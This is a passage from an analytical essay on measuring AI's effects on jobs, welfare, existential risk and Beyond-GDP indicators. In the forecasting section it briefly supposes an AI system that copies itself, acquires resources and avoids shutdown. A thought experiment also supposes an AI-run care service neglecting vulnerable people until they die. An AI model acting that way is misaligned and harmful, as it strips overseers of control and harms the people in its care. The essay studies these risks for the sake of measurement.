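Other details weaken the case that AI caused the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the difference between the most and least exposed from about 18 percentage points to nine. Graduates may have had a few bad years for other reasons. But AI may also mainly affect the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not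 estimates of what AI caused.

Another reason for caution is that similar falls in young workers' employment happened before generative AI existed. In official data by industry, Meng and Chen find that young workers' employment in industries exposed to AI has recently fallen by about 16%, relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after them. Employers evidently stop hiring young people for this kind of work in bad times anyway. The main difference is that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier periods, whereas recently their employment seems to have held up.

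Some researchers conclude that AI has had little effect because they find no clear difference between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. In its review of the evidence, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes one such result from a national survey. But a study can fail to find an effect because it is too imprecise. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen calculate how large an effect these studies can exclude. American workers use generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and say it saves them about a third of that time. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. When Meng and Chen repeated a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, they could rule out only effects larger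 than 0.39%. The finding of "no clear effect" is therefore compatible with employers having cut as many jobs as the time savings allowed. This imprecision is a real problem, but the closeness of the two numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, because Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

It is fairly likely that AI has made it harder for young people to start careers in jobs it can partly automate, and unlikely that it has yet reduced total employment by much. How much of the 19% gap AI caused is still very uncertain, so I don't give a precise share.

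A life satisfaction survey would not help here. Even if AI had put an adult out of work for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs, those people would make up about 0.6% of American adults. The national average would fall by about 0.004 points, and the survey would need around two million respondents a year to have a 50% chance of detecting the drop.

Different harms also require tracking different people. Young people suffer most from the lack of hiring, but among workers who have lost jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over are worst affected and take about five weeks longer to find work, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). A government that tracked only recent graduates would miss these older workers.

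### How soon the figures appear

Some statistics appear within days and others take years. The delays below are typical ones.

| Figure | How often | Delay before first publication |
|---|---|---|
| US payroll jobs | Monthly | About a week |
| US GDP | Quarterly | About a month |
| Deaths from all causes, where registration is good | Weekly | About two weeks |
| Final US deaths by cause | Yearly | About a year |
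| UK life satisfaction | Quarterly | A few months |
| US income poverty | Yearly | About nine months |
| Human Development Index | Yearly | More than a year (the 2025 edition used data for 2023) |
| Global Multidimensional Poverty Index | Yearly | Often several years, in countries without a new survey |

Fast figures are also less reliable. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, according to the first estimate. In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. A later revision could easily turn the November fall into a rise, or make it much larger.

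The table shows only part of the delay, because harm can take a long time to happen, as with deaths from cancers that doctors missed. Job losses may also come late. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If they do so again, many of AI's effects on employment will arrive in a recession, when firms are also laying people off for other reasons and the cause is hardest to identify. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect little hiring and few layoffs through 2027, then more displacement.

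Statistical categories can also be out of date. Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional economic statistics to reveal AI's transformation of the economy "only with long lags", since statisticians first have to revise their classifications and even their concepts. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with steam power. National accounts in the 19th century, had they existed, would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. To detect that, statisticians would have had to count new factories and textile workers in towns. Similarly, a newspaper might replace junior reporters with AI and keep a few editors to check its work. Official figures would show fewer journalists, but not that the remaining ones were doing a different job.

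One remedy is to publish figures sooner on the people most likely to be affected. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) includes a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI, built from the same payroll records. Governments could also ask the same groups a few questions about life satisfaction, purpose and loneliness. To track AI use itself, Coyle and Poquiz suggest watching electricity output, which is easy to measure and rises as data centres grow.

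### What a quiet decade proves

Measures of income, death rates, life satisfaction and poverty record what has already happened, so they don't detect the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. Suppose AI brings a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance of getting through a decade without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and in that case all four measures would be the same as if there had been no risk. Lifetime utility inferred from the value of a life is a partial exception, since it can reflect the dangers people foresee.

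A decade without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk was small. Someone might initially think that yearly risks of 1% and 0.01% are equally likely. After ten years without a disaster, they should still put the chance that the risk is 1% at 47.5%.

Economists handle this by calculating expected welfare, which weights each possible future by its probability. In the invented country from the earlier life table, life expectancy is 63.6 years. If AI halved the risk of death at every age below 80, it would rise to 75.5. But if the same AI also brought a 1% chance of extinction every year from now on, a newborn could expect to live only about 51 years, which is less than before. Official life expectancy would still rise by 12 years.

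The economist Charles Jones, who developed consumption-equivalent welfare with Peter Klenow, asks how much of this risk would be worth taking in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, a society decides how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone each year. If consumption today is 1, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

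The first part is the chance of surviving, and u(c) is how good life is at the new level of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because they would lose more by dying and an extra dollar benefits them less.

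If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, as in Jones and Klenow's formula, u(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which takes 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher, but the society has run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that u(c) = 7 − 1/c, the society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and it has run a risk of about 4%.

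These answers are so far apart that a government couldn't use the model to decide when to stop. In the model, that decision depends on the size of the risk and how much good further growth would do, so the government would need to know both. GDP growth wouldn't show when the risk had become too great, because it would be the same just before that point and just after it. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI would greatly reduce deaths from ordinary causes, since AI could then save lives as well as endanger them.

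### What forecasts can add

Research offers little data for estimating the 1%, since Luna Carmeno and colleagues classed 86% of the existential risk studies they reviewed as conceptual. The best available substitute is to ask many well-informed people for probabilities and record how their answers change.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament on these questions in 2022. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record on other questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are more useful as a starting point than as a current estimate.

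In a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The study counted both extinction and a collapse that left humanity with a tiny population or economy for a very long time as existential catastrophes. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including major declines in human wellbeing, the groups were much closer, at about 40% and 30%. The second question changed both the definition and the period, so it isn't clear which change narrowed the gap. Either way, readers learn little from a headline about "the risk from AI" unless it gives the exact question.

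The definitions also determine which bad futures count. A definition based on deaths, GDP or life satisfaction could leave out a country whose people were comfortable but had lost their power.

If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to check it. Forecasters' records on nearer-term questions offer some guidance, but they are mixed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger, but their mistake is a reason to allow for larger errors in their extinction forecasts.

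Forecasts are more useful when people link them to events whose outcomes will soon be known. In the 2024 study, one of the questions that mattered most to the disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose a forecaster gives this a one in three chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 9% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 5%. When the evaluators report, her estimate will move to 9% or 3%, so a government can learn before anyone has died whether she thinks the risk is higher or lower than she did.

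The same method would work for people's loss of power to AI. Forecasters could estimate the chance that in 2030 a particular city will still be able to run its social care for a month without AI. The city could then try it to test the forecast.

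## One number or many, and whose welfare counts

A city that ran its social care for a month without AI could compare the result with its figures on income, health and loneliness. If some of these measures had improved and others had worsened, somebody would have to judge whether people were better off overall. Countries face the same problem. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, members of the United Nations (UN) asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General gave the job to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 14 experts led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The group responded with *Counting What Counts* (2026).

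### The UN's 31 indicators

The experts propose a dashboard with four components.

| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Poverty, wealth share of the richest 1%, women's pay compared with men's |
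| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machines, young people outside work and education, trust in other people |

They think judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic", because faster productivity growth could coincide with mass unemployment and new weapons. None of the 31 indicators measures AI use, but several should respond to its effects. Loneliness would rise if companion apps displaced friends, and more young people would be out of work and education if firms stopped hiring junior staff.

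The dashboard is much weaker on political power. Only two indicators concern institutions: the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services, and the share who have confidence in the civil service. Nothing covers elections, free speech or people's influence over decisions. About half of the 31 indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but the experts left out the goals' question about whether people find decision-making inclusive and responsive. They class good governance as an "enabler" of progress and limit the dashboard to outcomes. Many of the people they consulted had also warned against politically sensitive indicators. A measure of voting rights would probably have counted as sensitive, since the proposal needs support from governments that don't hold free elections.

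In the imagined country where AI systems settle every policy, both institutional indicators could rise. Someone who gets a passport in ten minutes from a polite AI system will be satisfied with the service and may trust the civil service more, even if no human can change the rules. The wealth share of the richest 1% comes closer to measuring power, since the experts argue that concentrated wealth limits ordinary people's voice, but it would not change if power passed to AI systems without making anyone richer.

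Countries can add their own indicators. The British delegate Grace Wood told a UN meeting in July 2026 that her country's 59 measures include voter turnout. Turnout would be a useful indicator if people stopped voting because they thought it pointless, but it could also stay at 70% long after elections had stopped mattering.

### Why there is no headline number yet

The experts accept that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off when one indicator improves and another gets worse. They recommend developing a few headline numbers to publish alongside GDP, but they could not agree on any. Combining different indicators into one number requires value judgements, such as how much inequality matters, and different judgements can give very different results.

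The simpler of the two options they discussed would adjust household income per person for inequality. One way to do this is

adjusted income = income × (1 − G) / (1 − G*)

where G is the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, and G* is a fixed reference value. Suppose AI raises average income from $30,000 to $36,000 while G rises from 0.35 to 0.50. If the reference value is 0.35, adjusted income falls from $30,000 to about $27,700. The other option would also lower the figure wherever health, the environment or other parts of life fell short of a benchmark. For most of these, economists have yet to estimate how much income people would give up for an improvement.

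Governments haven't agreed on how many headline numbers to use either. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 governments and organisations sent in comments over the summer. The resulting September paper records that some want no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. Spain and Malaysia, which lead the talks, restarted them in November with a plan for consultations and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026), in *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, thinks the process may take years.

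### How weights decide the result

Suppose a government has to choose between two ways of introducing AI. It forecasts the outcome of each, scoring health and freedom on scales from 0 to 1. Outcome A scores 0.9 on health and 0.5 on freedom. Outcome B scores 0.7 on health and 0.75 on freedom.

| Method | Outcome A | Outcome B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.725 | B |
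| Ordinary average, health counts double | 0.767 | 0.717 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.671 | 0.725 | B |
| Geometric mean, health counts double | 0.740 | 0.716 | A |

A scores 0.2 higher than B on health and 0.25 lower on freedom, so A scores higher on an ordinary weighted average whenever health counts more than 1.25 times as much as freedom. An official who preferred A could get that result with weights of 60% for health and 40% for freedom, which look moderate.

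The choice of scale also works as a weight. If statisticians decided that nobody's health could plausibly fall below 0.5, and made that the new zero, A's health score would become 0.8 and B's would become 0.4. With equal weights, A would then win, with an overall score of 0.65 to B's 0.575.

A geometric mean, as in the Human Development Index, penalises uneven results. With equal weights, A gets √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671, so B's lead grows from 0.025 to 0.054. For A to score higher, health now has to count about 1.6 times as much as freedom. But a geometric mean still lets gains in one area cancel losses in another, unless a score reaches zero. If health doubled from 0.45 to 0.9 while freedom halved from 0.5 to 0.25, the equally weighted mean would stay the same.

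### Dashboard or index?

A dashboard avoids these problems by reporting the four scores separately. Nobody has to accept a statistician's weights, and A's low score on freedom stays visible however good its health score is. This matters most for things people have a right to, because a government can't make up for leaving people homeless by improving the schools. A dashboard is also more useful for deciding what to do, since a minister who learns only that an index has fallen doesn't know whether the problem is in the hospitals or the courts.

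One argument for a single number is that it attracts more attention than a long list. The Sustainable Development Goals have 252 indicators, and Hoffren, writing for Finland's statistical office in *YK:n pääsihteerin tilaama raportti*, says people consider the set too broad and complicated to challenge GDP. A set of 31 is better, but a government could still choose which results to publicize. If each indicator were equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others, at least ten would improve more than 98% of the time. A government that reported a single number would have to explain any year in which that number got worse.

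A more fundamental argument is that weights are unavoidable. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, points out that anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard is implicitly ranking its contents. If a minister adds up the scores and chooses A, she has given health more than 1.25 times the weight of freedom. With an index, voters could see that weight and object to it.

Fleurbaey, an economist who advised the UN group, therefore wants both an index and a dashboard. He thinks statisticians should start from a theory of what makes a society good, derive an index from it, and then break the index down into a dashboard that shows why it changed. Since people disagree about the theory, he proposes a separate index for each of four schools of thought: egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian.

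These indices could give very different measures of how AI affects welfare. In a simple version of the libertarian one, a person's score is their income after taxes and benefits, divided by their market earnings. The owner of an AI company who earns $1 million and pays $400,000 in tax scores 0.6. A man who has lost his job to AI, earns $1,000 from odd jobs and receives $14,000 in benefits scores 15, so the owner counts as far worse off. Fleurbaey concedes that this may look extreme, but thinks people who hold the libertarian view deserve statistics that reflect it. The risk is that each government will quote whichever of the four indices makes it look best.

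For most decisions about AI, a dashboard that also states how the ranking depends on the weights seems better than a list of indicators or a single total alone. In the example, officials could report that B is better unless health counts at least 1.25 times as much as freedom. This helps a minister decide and leaves the value judgement to people accountable for it.

### An index of living standards

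Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower index in *Progressing Beyond GDP*. They are economists who work with the UN but write in a personal capacity, and they worry that AI will widen the gap between average output and a typical household's living standards. Their Multidimensional Living Standards Index (MLSI) has five parts: opportunities to work, disposable income, affordable necessities, economic and social security, and environmental security. Two or three indicators per part would appear every year, and a dashboard of eight or nine per part would appear every two or three years. They compare this to a doctor who takes a patient's pulse at every visit but orders blood tests less often.

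They leave out feelings, trust and other subjective measures because they think economists will more readily accept a number built from material facts. They would then combine the index with GDP:

headline number = 0.4 × GDP per person + 0.6 × MLSI

Suppose GDP per person and the MLSI both start at 100. If an AI boom raises GDP by 10% and all five parts of the MLSI fall by 5%, the headline number rises to 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 95 = 101, even though living standards have fallen in every area the index covers. Samans and colleagues suggest that governments could also report the two halves separately, which would show this fall to anyone who looked past the headline number.

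Some of the yearly indicators are also poor measures of how AI affects welfare. Labour productivity, one of the three indicators for disposable income, would rise if AI did more of the work, even if workers' pay did not. Another is the average wage, which a few very highly paid engineers could pull up. The longer dashboard includes median household income, a much better guide to how a typical family is doing. It also includes the share of workers covered by collective bargaining, so it covers power slightly better than the UN's 31 indicators do, though only power at work.

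### Averages and the worst off

Anyone who builds an index also has to decide how to combine people. Fleurbaey suggests a formula that can give extra weight to those who are worst off:

W = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is each person's wellbeing, and ρ sets how much priority the worst off get. When ρ is 0, W is the ordinary average. As ρ approaches 1, W becomes the geometric mean, and when ρ is very large, W is close to the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Jones and Klenow's inequality term works similarly for consumption.

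Suppose everyone in a country has a wellbeing of 5 before AI arrives. Afterwards half the population is at 9 and half is at 3.

| Priority for the worst off | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 5 | 6 |
| Some (ρ = 1) | 5 | 5.2 |
| More (ρ = 2) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Complete (ρ → ∞) | 5 | 3 |

Whether AI has made this country better off depends entirely on ρ, and no data can settle which value is right. Utilitarians choose 0 because they think a gain in wellbeing matters equally whoever receives it. They can still favour giving money to the poor, since a dollar usually does more for a poor person. Others object that choosing 0 treats the people who dropped to 3 as if someone else's gain could compensate them. Fleurbaey notes that even Richard Layard, a prominent utilitarian, recommends giving special attention to the most miserable.

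### People who die and people who are never born

Average wellbeing covers only the people still in the population, so it can rise when the worst off die. Suppose 90% of a country's people have a wellbeing of 7 and 10% have a wellbeing of 2, so the average is 6.5. If an AI-run care service neglected the second group until they all died, the average would rise to 7. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make this error larger, because the lowest score would rise from 2 to 7.

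Total wellbeing correctly falls, from 650 to 630 for every 100 people, as long as a life at 2 is better than being dead. Statisticians can also account for deaths by multiplying average life satisfaction by life expectancy, or at least publish deaths next to the average. The UN dashboard includes healthy life expectancy, which would fall. Its other measure of early death, potential years of life lost, counts only people under 75, so deaths among neglected 80-year-olds would not change it.

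Births that never happen are harder to account for. Suppose AI companions lead so many people to stay childless that the population halves over a century, while everyone alive has a wellbeing of 7 throughout. Average wellbeing would stay at 7, and income per person and life expectancy might not change either. If people stopped having children altogether, all these averages could stay high until the last generation died.

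Total wellbeing would reflect the loss, since 5 billion people at 7 have half the total of 10 billion at 7. But ranking worlds by total wellbeing leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A trillion people at 0.1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion, compared with 70 billion for 10 billion people at 7, yet few people would prefer the first world. Many people also doubt that a missing birth is a loss to anyone, because the person never exists. On that view, though, it would be hard to explain in terms of welfare alone what was wrong with humanity dying out because people were content not to have children.

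A government can watch for the problem without settling this dispute. It could publish the birth rate and ask people whether they have as many children as they want. The answers would help explain a falling birth rate, which can mean that women have more choice or that people who want a family can't find a partner. Samans and colleagues list the fertility rate as an option for their longer dashboard, but as a sign of economic and social security for people already alive.

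### Other countries and later generations

A country's national statistics leave out AI's effects on people in other countries. Suppose AI raises life satisfaction by 0.5 points for the 10 million people of a country that sells it, and lowers it by 0.1 points for 100 million people elsewhere whose call centres close. The first group gains 5 million points in total and the second loses 10 million, but the selling country's statistics would show only the gain.

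The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants indicators of these spillovers, including ones for technology and cyberactivity, but found no comprehensive set. It suggests that the World Bank or a similar body start developing a method in 2027. Until a method exists, a country could at least survey workers abroad who label data for its AI companies or have lost jobs to those companies' products.

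People who haven't been born yet can't answer surveys, so the experts measure what the present generation will leave them. They divide this into produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital. If a country built data centres while its young people dropped out of work and education, its produced capital would rise and its human capital would fall. The experts track environmental limits separately, because growth in one kind of capital could otherwise hide damage to nature.

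Human institutions need the same protection, but the only indicator of institutional capital is confidence in the civil service. A growing risk of extinction from AI would not lower any of the five kinds of capital either, so a country could appear to be providing well for future generations while making it less likely that they would ever exist.

How much that risk should count depends on the weight given to later lives. If a government discounted welfare by 2% a year, a life 100 years from now would count about a seventh as much as one today, and a life 500 years from now about one twenty-thousandth as much. Most philosophers see no reason to value people less because they live later. But with no discount, even a tiny risk of extinction could outweigh almost any benefit to people alive now, which many voters would find hard to accept.

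### Indicators designed for AI

The measures that Ruan and colleagues designed for AI are meant for judging a single project, such as a company's decision to introduce a chatbot. They define the return on flourishing as

RoF = ΔF / C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing compared with what would have happened without the project, and C is what the project costs. F is a weighted sum of their six kinds of wellbeing, from physical to planetary.

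Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs in stages over a year, so that departments still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under their rules, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or leaving more decisions to staff.

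Those rules are the best part of the proposal. A company should expand a project only if its overall return is positive, no dimension falls below an agreed minimum, and no group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under different weights, and the project must do at least as well as the available alternatives. In the earlier choice between A and B, a minimum of 0.6 for freedom would rule out A, however much weight health received. Any index that includes human power seems to need a minimum like this, because people may be unable to regain influence they have lost.

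The ratio itself can mislead. A project that produces 10 units of flourishing for $1 million has twice the return of one that produces 500 units for $100 million, but the second does 50 times as much good. If a government can afford either but not both, it should usually choose the second.

Averages can mislead here too. Suppose 1,800 of the workers have a wellbeing of 7 and the other 200 have a wellbeing of 4. If the company dismisses the 200, the average among its staff rises from 6.7 to 7. The rule against unacceptable losses would prevent this only if researchers kept surveying people after they left.

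Ruan and colleagues account for the worst off better than most, since their formula can give extra weight to disadvantaged people. Their planetary dimension covers future generations' need for a healthy environment, but not the chance that humanity dies out. They suggest birth rates as one sign of the state of relationships. They give little attention to power. Civic participation is one of many possible indicators of relational wellbeing, so a project could raise the total while leaving citizens with less influence over their government.

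The Flourishing AI Benchmark tests AI models themselves. It scored 28 models' answers on seven dimensions and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which was meant to stop strong areas from concealing weak ones but only partly does so. A model that scored 0.9 on six dimensions and 0.2 on relationships would still get 0.73 overall, the same as a model that scored 0.73 on everything. A parent choosing a chatbot for a lonely teenager would need to see the relationships score separately.
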